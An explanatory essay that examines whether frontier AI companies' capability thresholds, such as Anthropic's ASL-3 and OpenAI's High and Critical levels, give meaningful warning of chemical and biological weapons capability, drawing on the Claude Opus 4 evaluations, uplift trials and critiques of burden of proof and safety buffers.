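# Do frontier model safety thresholds such as ASL-3 give meaningful warning of catastrophic misuse capability?

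## What a capability threshold is and what it is meant to trigger

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company describes the most dangerous abilities its models might acquire and what it will do if they acquire them. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. Other companies followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, covers twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. OpenAI has a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California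 and the European Union.

These policies center on capability thresholds, which describe levels of model ability at which a company is to apply stronger safeguards. Companies write thresholds for several dangers, including cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research, but they have come closest to agreement on chemical and biological weapons. Building such a weapon has required people with rare training, and a model that can teach, troubleshoot and plan might let someone do without them. A threshold is supposed to give warning before that happens. Judging how good the warning is requires knowing what companies have committed to look for and what they do when they find it.

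### From a threat to a safeguard

Under a capability threshold, a model that can do a certain thing may be released only once certain protections are in place. For example, the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model in two circumstances. Either the model's abilities fell well short of every threshold, or they had passed one and Anthropic had already installed the stronger safeguards and checked that the model did not need even stronger ones.

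OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the five steps that lead to such a decision. The first is to name a threat. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if there is a plausible path to severe harm, evaluators can measure the relevant ability, the harm was not possible with the tools of roughly 2021, and the damage would be immediate or beyond remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Biological and chemical weapons meet these criteria. Political persuasion did not, and OpenAI removed it from the framework in 2025. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting.

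A company then has to turn the threat into a description of something a model can do. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares this approach with the alternatives. A company could base its threshold on the amount of computing power used in training, which is simple to measure but tracks danger poorly. It could also use a stated probability of a stated number of deaths, which measures risk directly but which nobody can estimate reliably. Ability is a compromise because it is easier to test than risk and tracks risk better than computing power does.

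The third step is testing, which OpenAI begins with automated evaluations. For each one, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. If doubt remains, it can commission manual probing by experts, tests by outside evaluators, or laboratory studies, all of which take longer. Evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do, and they give it the best supporting software available. This effort to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find techniques that its evaluators missed.

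Someone must then judge whether the ability is present, because no score settles that alone. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and the soundness of the tests, then makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process. The decision depends heavily on where the burden of proof lies. A test can rule out a dangerous ability by showing that the model fails at something any dangerous model could do, but it is harder to confirm that the ability is present. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can pass some of its evaluations without having reached the threshold, and says it has treated models as having reached it when it could not show that they were below it. In its system card for *ChatGPT agent* (the report a company publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards), OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive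 evidence" of the ability in question and applied the safeguards anyway. Anthropic moved in the same direction in October 2024, when it replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

The last step is to put safeguards in place. OpenAI commits to having them ready before it releases a model at the lower of its two levels, and during development for a model at the higher one. It also says it will start building them once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. METR found that eight of the policies it compared go further and set conditions for halting development.

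### Thresholds and safety levels

ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, is a set of safeguards. The capability threshold is the ability that calls for those safeguards. People often confuse the two by speaking of "an ASL-3 model", because Anthropic used "ASL" for models as well as protections in the first version of its policy. It confined the term to protections in October 2024.

Anthropic can put a model under ASL-3 without having established that the model is dangerous, and it did so when it first activated the level in May 2025. A model's ASL-3 status therefore describes Anthropic's precautions and is only indirect evidence about the model itself. The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) narrows the term again, using safety levels to describe the protections the company has now. For more capable future models, it specifies the kind of safety argument a developer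 should be able to make, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

ASL-3 consists of two standards. The deployment standard is meant to stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. The security standard is meant to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A company needs both because, as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) points out, a person who obtains the weights may be able to remove the model's protections.

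On the page where it records changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) still carries the outline of both standards that it drew up in October 2024. Deployment has four layers:

- access controls, which allow lighter restrictions for users whom Anthropic has vetted
- classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones
- slower and more thorough monitoring of the model's answers after the fact
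- a procedure for detecting jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its restrictions) and closing them quickly

Anthropic's current policy adds a commitment to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose. Anthropic also commits to keep testing them by attacking them itself, rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, and using intelligence about real attackers.

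The security outline is longer and more ordinary. Few employees can access the weights, a second person must approve each access, company machines run only authorised software, and hired specialists simulate break-ins. Since May 2025 the standard has excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a foreign state from the threats it covers. Anthropic argues that the weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak would enable more readily than a theft.

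### The definitions now in force

Anthropic has two weapons thresholds, currently defined in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold if it has "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical ..." make or acquire, and use, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic now calls this threshold CB-1, but used to call it CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

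The novel-weapons threshold (formerly CBRN-4, now CB-2), which Anthropic rewrote in May 2026, concerns weapons that do not yet exist. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development. Under the policy, this means a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, could use the model to take such a weapon from design through to deployment. The weapon must be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The test also requires that, if the best AI models were still those of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to do the same work.

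OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, are roughly parallel to Anthropic's. A model is High in this area if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in US health authorities' most serious class. A model would also be Critical if it could run the whole production of a biological threat, even an existing one, through connected equipment with no human involved. Anthropic has no counterpart to this last criterion.

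These definitions date from April 2025 and may not last. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI has kept using the two levels in the meantime, and in September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical, for its ability in cyberattacks.

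Google DeepMind has a single Critical Capability Level for these weapons, which also covers radiological and nuclear ones. A model reaches it if, in scenarios the company has worked out beforehand, it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 the company added a second level below the first, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have their second levels above the first. This Tracked Capability Level is for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but less than severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google DeepMind updated to cover the new level, says the aim is to spot less extreme risks sooner.

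| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | Towards what harm | What the company undertakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | No baseline given | Weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections, maintained or improved |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams with recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 | New weapons; an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more kinds of use; advice to policymakers |
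| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards before outside release; security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or no human at all | No baseline in the definition | A highly dangerous new threat, or fully automated production | A halt to development until adequate safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Safeguards and a written safety case before outside release |

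The last column does not show that some companies' commitments are firmer than others. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and for novel weapons the recommendation is much more demanding.

The Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks of six member companies as they stood in May 2025. Despite differences in wording, nearly all had some version of a threshold the forum calls "non-expert uplift". A model meets it if it significantly helps people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use biological weapons, relative to other resources. Several members also had a threshold for help to highly trained people, but they set it at different levels. The forum cautions that someone with the necessary information may still lack a laboratory or the materials. It therefore recommends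 that companies use the non-expert threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards.

### What uplift means

Every definition in the table depends on uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the internet or other existing resources alone. Suppose a proportion *p*₀ of one group succeeds at a task with existing resources, and a proportion *p*₁ of a similar group succeeds with the same resources plus the model. Uplift is the gap between these proportions, expressed as either a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or a ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀.

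Whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference can change which case looks worse. If one untrained person in a thousand would succeed without the model and five would with it, the ratio is five, but only four more people in a thousand succeed. If the model raises the number of successful science graduates from 200 in a thousand to 300, the ratio is only 1.5, but a hundred more succeed. Anthropic's "significantly" and OpenAI's "meaningful" leave open which of these is the bigger problem. Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm" points towards the difference, but it also depends on how many people would try and how much damage each success would do, which no test of a model can measure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, raises a related objection that the definition of High could fit a model that helps one novice in ten thousand or one that helps them all.

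Neither *p*₀ nor *p*₁ has a value until someone specifies who the people are, what they have without the model, and what counts as success. Every threshold definition therefore depends on these three choices, so the same model can be above one company's threshold and below another's.

The significance of a model's help depends partly on who receives it. A model that explains laboratory technique clearly may greatly expand what a beginner can do but add nothing for a professional. In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in 2025, Microsoft graded help with a known weapon as High if the recipient had a scientific education and Critical if the recipient had little skill. Amazon asked whether a non-expert could "reliably" produce and use the weapon, which is harder for a model to bring about than one lucky success.

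The choice of baseline is less obvious and probably more important. If evaluators compare each new model with whatever is available at the time, and every release adds two percentage points to the success rate, no single release looks alarming, even though five releases raise the rate by ten points. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, prevents this but has two drawbacks. A trial run in 2026 cannot easily give its control group the internet of 2021, and a model can be far above the old baseline while adding nothing to what a rival's model already offers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both take rival models into account later, when they decide how strong the safeguards need to be. The Forum regards the right baseline as an open question.

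OpenAI uses two figures for the scale of harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured. In the document OpenAI wrote for regulators, it starts at more than fifty deaths, or a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. Both documents use identical wording to describe the novice and the known weapon. The scale Anthropic has in mind is also unclear. It explains "catastrophic risk" with examples such as threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems, but few existing chemical weapons could do either, so the term presumably has a looser sense in the known-weapons threshold.

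### Four conditions for a meaningful warning

A company can define a threshold carefully and still learn little from it. A meaningful warning has to come early enough and change what somebody does. The company also has to raise it when the dangerous ability is present, and only then.

A warning must come before release at the latest, and in practice earlier, because classifiers and security controls take time to build and a government that wants to prepare needs even longer. Companies have tried to build in a margin. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to signal that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often if progress speeds up. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024, saying the science of evaluation was not mature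 enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

The second and third conditions conflict. OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that the evaluations catch, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. A company can always improve recall by lowering the bar for flagging a model, but it will then flag more harmless ones. This happens when a company treats a model as dangerous whenever it cannot prove otherwise. It is less likely to miss a danger, but its classifiers block biologists' legitimate questions and its next alarm is less credible. Anthropic cited both kinds of error as reasons for abandoning its fixed tests, which might overlook new risks or be stricter than the real threshold of concern. Either error is hard to quantify, because doing so requires knowing independently which models were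 dangerous, and there have been few frontier models to count.

The fourth condition depends on what the company would have done without the warning. If a company crosses a threshold and applies safeguards it had already decided on for legal or commercial reasons, the warning was accurate but made no difference. A company may also respond by changing the threshold. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to reset an alert threshold when a model sets off the alert but the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant. Resetting it can be a sensible correction of a test that was too easy or a way of carrying on as before, and outsiders can tell which only if the company publishes its reasons.

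## The view that thresholds work as a precaution

Defenders of thresholds argue that a company does not need proof that a model is dangerous, which it rarely has. In their view, a threshold works if it makes the company add safeguards once tests can no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic is the main defender of this position and acted on it in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

The argument depends on too few safeguards being a much worse mistake than too many. If a company puts strong safeguards on a harmless model, it pays for some extra computing and blocks some legitimate questions, but it can remove the safeguards later. Releasing a dangerous model without them may contribute to a pandemic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, contrasted the ten or a hundred people a terrorist might otherwise kill with the millions who died of COVID-19, in an interview with Perrigo for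 the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

Suppose an unguarded model has a probability *p* of enabling a catastrophe that would kill *L* people, and safeguards remove a fraction *r* of that probability. On average the safeguards save *p* × *r* × *L* lives. If *p* is one in ten thousand, *L* is a million and *r* is a half, that comes to fifty lives, which would justify a good deal of computing and inconvenience to many biologists. Nobody knows the real value of *p*. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the possibility of AI helping people to make the weapons ASL-3 is meant to guard against as "uncertain and not yet empirically established", and says it could not be quantified from real-world statistics. The precautionary case needs only a *p* that is not negligible, but it weakens as the safeguards become more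 burdensome. A company that had to halt development, as OpenAI's Critical level can require, would want stronger grounds than being unable to prove a model safe.

### The release of Claude Opus 4

The first warning came in early 2025, when Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The model gave better advice than its predecessor on key steps towards a weapon, but even the best plan written with its help contained mistakes that would have made the plan fail. Anthropic released the model under ASL-2, its baseline protections, and predicted a "substantial probability" that the next model would need ASL-3.

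According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic then decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed, and it expected the first version of the protections to require a lot of refinement. Anthropic had therefore largely settled on the safeguards before it finished testing Opus 4. It still had to establish through testing that Opus 4 did not need more than ASL-3, and that Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it, could stay at ASL-2.

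Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes how the company reached its decision. Evaluators tested several versions of each model during training, including versions without safeguards, and compiled all the scores in a report. A second internal team reviewed and criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then made the decision. Anthropic ran its own tests only for biological weapons. For chemical weapons it relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes, and for nuclear and radiological weapons on a US government agency, whose results it does not publish. The public evidence therefore concerns only one of the four kinds of weapon the threshold then covered.

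| Test | Line Anthropic set | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score as a multiple of the control group's | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is a significant added risk | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% rules it in | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | As above | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
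| Weapons questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | 27 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Probing by biosecurity staff at Deloitte | No fixed line | Did not warrant ASL-3 | Too little improvement to increase harm | Substantially more risk in some steps |

The virology tasks separated the models most clearly. Deloitte, a consulting firm, built them with SecureBio and Signature Science, two organisations with biosecurity expertise. Models had to work through a long process that required both design and laboratory knowledge. On the first task Opus 4 scored 83%, above the line Anthropic had set for concluding that a model had the ability, though the company said only that the result increased its concern. The score was Opus 4's best in five attempts. For another biology test, Anthropic preferred the average to the best attempt because an attacker could not tell which answer was right, and the same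 doubt applies to this score.

Other results suggested less risk. Opus 4 did no better than its predecessors on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considered the hand grading unreliable. Deloitte's staff questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Yet several red-teamers, outside experts Anthropic had asked to probe the models for dangerous abilities, reported that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently" from anything they had tested before. This is the strongest outside testimony for Anthropic's decision, but it is hard to weigh because the company did not say which experts gave it.

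Anthropic concluded from this mixed record that it had not established whether Opus 4 had crossed the known-weapons threshold, and that it "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". It did rule out that the model had crossed the novel-weapons threshold. A specialist who spent two days on more advanced problems found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, and unlikely to give experts a worrying amount of help.

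Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4. Both of its virology scores fell between 50% and 80%, a range where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation, so the tests did not rule the ability out. Anthropic cleared the model on the evidence as a whole, giving weight to Deloitte's opinion and the planning trial. In the first edition of the system card, it acknowledged that the trial had used an earlier, probably less capable version of Sonnet 4, but it did not expect further work to change its decision. In practice, Anthropic's rule was to act when the evidence as a whole looked worrying, which gives it more discretion than a rule to act whenever any test leaves doubt.

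### The planning trial

The planning trial was the only test of what people could do with the models. Anthropic hired participants through Sepal AI and Mercor, two companies that supply contract workers, and divided them into groups of eight to ten. Each had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, but nobody made anything. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed, unpublished rubric covering the main steps.

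The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error, so the trial found no uplift if uplift means an increase in the proportion of people who succeed. Anthropic instead divided each group's average score by the control group's. This measures how much closer people got to a sound plan, which may or may not track how many would eventually succeed. Anthropic later added in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that participants who had used the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors. It also disclosed that a 2024 laboratory pilot, in which eight people did basic procedures, had found no benefit from Claude.

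Opus 4's multiple of 2.53 was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company decided it was close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the danger. Given the uncertainty in the scores, that was sensible. The average scores of the control group and the Opus 4 group each had a margin of 13 points either way. At the extremes of those margins, the multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both of Anthropic's cutoffs. Grading added more uncertainty. Anthropic had originally reported a multiple of about 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7, but it fell to 1.53 under Deloitte's revised rubric. That change is twice as large as the gap between Opus 4's multiple and the 2.8 cutoff.

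Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, identified a more basic problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. A fivefold increase over a control score of 25% would require a score of 125%. Unless scores can exceed 100%, which Anthropic did not specify, even perfect plans would score only four times as high as the control group. Anthropic offered a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative test but did not define it. Ho and Berg guessed that it meant the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the assisted group's score. If so, the two tests are equivalent, since a fivefold increase gives (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8, and perfect plans would reach only 0.75. If it means the plain difference between the scores, the assisted group would need 105%.

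The Sonnet 3.7 system card suggests how this happened. Anthropic had worked out the fivefold figure for a "real-world" trial, in which people would have to overcome practical obstacles as well as write a plan. Very few people would succeed at that unaided, so a fivefold increase is easy to imagine. Anthropic then applied the same figure to written plans, which it considered cautious because a good plan is much easier to produce than a weapon. But when the control group scores high, the assisted group can't score many times higher, so the borrowed figure may have been less cautious than Anthropic intended. By this measure, the trial could fail to rule out that a model was dangerous, but it could never show that one was. For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also set a threshold that participants could reach, an average score of 80% in the assisted group. Opus 4's assisted group averaged 63%, well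 below that threshold.

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight companies and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still judged Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the danger remained plausible given the results. These two conclusions are compatible only if the company that wants to release a model bears the burden of proof, as the precautionary view requires. Ho and Berg also warned that outsiders have to take the results on trust, and that companies have an incentive to test or report too little. Anthropic's decision went against that incentive, although a company known for its concern with safety also benefits from being seen as careful.

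### Safeguards, deadlines and imitators

Anthropic's first claim is that its policy got safeguards built before they were needed, and the published record supports most of this. The company had released its research on the new classifiers by the time it launched Sonnet 3.7. Before launching Opus 4, it paid outsiders to attack those classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. It also repeated its standard test of harmful requests with the safeguards on, and they blocked every harmful answer about biology that Opus 4 had given without them. For security, Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights.

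It is harder to say whether the safeguards arrived before they were needed, because nobody has established when the need began. The safeguards also did not cover everything the threshold did, since the new classifiers at first dealt only with biological weapons. About a week before the release, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the security standard the company had to meet.

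Defenders also say that a threshold gives the company a deadline, because it cannot sell a model until the protections are ready. Perrigo reported that Claude was then bringing in more than $2 billion a year, so a delay would have been expensive. Kaplan said Anthropic was trying to be "proactively prepared" to avoid affecting customers. In a February 2026 review of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers because it needed to comply with ASL-3, and that it had done so at reasonable cost.

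The evidence here comes almost entirely from Anthropic, and we can't observe what the company would have done without a policy. It might have built classifiers anyway, to protect its reputation or to satisfy governments. Still, it predicted the need for protections, tested them and launched with them in place within a few months, as a company working to a deadline would. Anthropic was able to meet this deadline, but in the same review it conceded that the protections it had envisaged for more capable models might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. A company that can't meet its own requirements is likely to change its policy.

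Anthropic also credits its policy with spreading similar frameworks to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, but the timing alone does not show that Anthropic's policy was the cause. Stronger evidence came in July 2025, two months after the Opus 4 release, when OpenAI made its own precautionary decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

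OpenAI then made the precaution routine. When it released GPT-5, it repeated its explanation for ChatGPT agent almost word for word, and in August 2026 it was still treating new versions of its models as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's framework already allowed such a decision, so Anthropic's example may have mattered less than Anthropic believes. But two leading competitors had now accepted the burden of safeguards without waiting for proof, so neither could gain an advantage over the other by insisting on proof first.

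Companies were slower to copy the testing. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. Ho and Berg found no published results of biological risk tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. They also noted that nobody knew how o4-mini, an OpenAI model they considered about as capable as Opus 4, would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. If the trial justified caution at Anthropic, users may have had similar help from other companies' models that had not been tested this way. The spread of frameworks is no longer good evidence of imitation, because California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them. Anthropic counts those laws as a success too, saying that voluntary policies helped to inform them.

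### What a precaution tells outsiders

Outsiders can learn little from a company's decision to apply safeguards if it does so whenever it cannot rule out danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company applies safeguards to 95% of dangerous models and also to 60% of harmless ones, because its tests cannot clear them. Someone who initially thought a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous should raise that estimate only to about 15% if the company applies safeguards, but lower it to about 1% if the company decides they are unnecessary. Under a precautionary threshold, outsiders therefore learn more when a company clears a model than when it applies safeguards, provided that it clears models only on good evidence. By that reasoning, outsiders should have learned more from the decision on Sonnet 4 than from the decision on Opus 4, but Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 despite two inconclusive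 virology results.

Anthropic acknowledged the limits of its evidence from the start. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Kaplan told Perrigo. In May 2025 Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the ASL-3 protections if it found the model was below the threshold. Nine months later the company still could not say whether its models had crossed that threshold.

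Anthropic wanted the thresholds to govern its own releases, but it also hoped that when a model reached one, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic admitted that this had mostly not happened. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", and its uncertainty made for "a weak external case for taking multilateral action". A government deciding whether to require the same safeguards of every developer could learn from the Opus 4 release that Anthropic was unable to show its model was safe, but it could learn very little about how dangerous the model was.

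## The view that thresholds warn too late or too vaguely

Some critics see the uncertainty around Opus 4 as a lasting problem with thresholds. They fear that a model could acquire a catastrophic ability while evaluators are still unsure whether it has done so. The threshold would then produce no warning, or one too hedged for anyone outside the developer to act on. Much of the evidence for this view comes from Anthropic.

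### The zone of ambiguity

In its February 2026 review, Anthropic said it was in the "zone of ambiguity" because its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It could no longer use failed tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high, because many people who know the biology could not make a weapon. Anthropic had looked for stronger evidence, including from a large laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

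When models pass a test, evaluators have usually written a harder one. By 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute had found that leading models answered difficult biology questions about as well as PhD students who had an hour per question and access to the internet. Models still did much worse than researchers at working out why an experiment had gone wrong, in a test by FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science. But only the researchers in that comparison could use tools, so it may have understated what the models could do. A company that argues its models are safe because they still fail some test will eventually run out of such tests, and by then it may not have built one that could demonstrate danger.

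A footnote in the 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy anticipated a "substantial period" in which the company could not show that a model was close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk. Anthropic still found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. The difficulty extends beyond weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the decision required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Evaluators can test research skills far more freely than weapon-making, so secrecy and legal limits cannot fully explain the difficulty.

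Ambiguity was only one reason governments did not act on Anthropic's findings. The company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over regulation. Clearer evidence might have met the same resistance, although it would have been harder to dismiss.

### The unequal burden of proof

Critics argue that doubtful cases tend to end in a finding of "not crossed" because that finding requires less evidence. Evaluators need evidence about nearly every step between an idea and a usable weapon to establish that a model has crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but they can conclude that it has not by pointing to a single necessary step where the model fails or its ability is uncertain. No company can test the whole process, because that would mean making a weapon. Evaluators instead test knowledge, planning and isolated tasks, and a sceptic can always reply that the results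 are suggestive but insufficient.

Suppose a dangerous model can help with all ten steps of some process, and evaluators have a 90% chance of demonstrating its ability at each one. If those chances are independent, evaluators will demonstrate all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If ethics or law prevents them from testing even one step, they can never demonstrate all ten. The company can therefore fail to identify a dangerous model even if everyone acts in good faith.

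A single missing step can be a good reason for reassurance if every route to a weapon requires it and neither the model nor its users can do it. The critics are right when evaluators count a step they could not test as one the model failed, or forget that a skilled team might complete the missing step itself. The critics' argument is weaker against the known-weapons threshold, which a model can reach by giving significant help without covering the whole process. Even so, *Behold Mythos!*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use its new model, Claude Mythos 5, in this way.

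A cautious company can offset the imbalance by deciding in advance how it will treat doubt. To clear a model under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to make a case that covered the most likely threats and showed that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful results. If it could not make that case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Under this rule, which Anthropic applied to Opus 4, an untested step was a reason to add safeguards.

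The same rule would have been much harder to follow for novel weapons, because in 2025 Anthropic expected a model above the novel-weapons threshold to need ASL-4 protections, which it had not yet defined. Companies can more easily err on the side of caution when they already have the safeguards and can afford them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also does not include the rule. The company now commits to discussing "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds" in its Risk Reports, the periodic public assessments it began in 2026. Because this depends on what the company believes, with no stated default for cases of doubt, it leaves more room for the bias that critics describe.

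Critics cite Mythos 5 as an example. Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons but judged that it had not reached the one for novel weapons. It called the second finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic took protective measures against both dangers anyway. Critics object that it did so at its own discretion, with no trigger set beforehand, so outsiders could not have predicted the precaution and cannot count on it next time, though they do not object to the precaution itself. The company reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, again with "some uncertainty".

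### The safety buffer

Anthropic meant the tests in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to trigger early, so that it would have time to build safeguards. Anthropic (2023) measured this margin in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without any improvement in training methods. It would test its models whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the point where the tests triggered and the point where a model became dangerous.

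The buffer had to be larger than the gap between tests. If a model becomes dangerous at effective compute *D*, a sixfold buffer means the tests are set to trigger at *D*/6. In the worst case, a model is just below *D*/6 at one test and the next test comes after fourfold growth, at two-thirds of *D*. The test still triggers before the model is dangerous, and effective compute can grow by another half while the evaluators finish their work. With a threefold buffer, the next test could come at 4*D*/3, when the model was already dangerous.

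If an alarm went off before Anthropic had the required security in place, the company was supposed to pause training immediately and work out whether the model was really close to the threshold or the test had been too strict. If the test was too strict, Anthropic would write a new one and update its policy before resuming training.

All of this depended on knowing *D*. To put an alarm at a sixth of the dangerous level, evaluators have to know what score a dangerous model would get and how fast scores rise with effective compute. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one unnamed area to establish the buffer. Its techniques did not allow "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it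 might need numerical predictions in future.

Anthropic replaced the number with informal judgement. It kept the fourfold trigger for full testing but allowed six months between rounds instead of three, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Under the 2025 edition, Anthropic had to make "informal forecasts" of how much a model's results might improve before the next round through further training and better elicitation. It also had to leave some margin in case someone stole or modified the model, although it conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training until ASL-3 protections were ready.

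A forecast of this kind worked at least once, in the months before Opus 4. But informal forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, and they are least reliable when abilities jump unexpectedly, which is when a buffer would be most useful.

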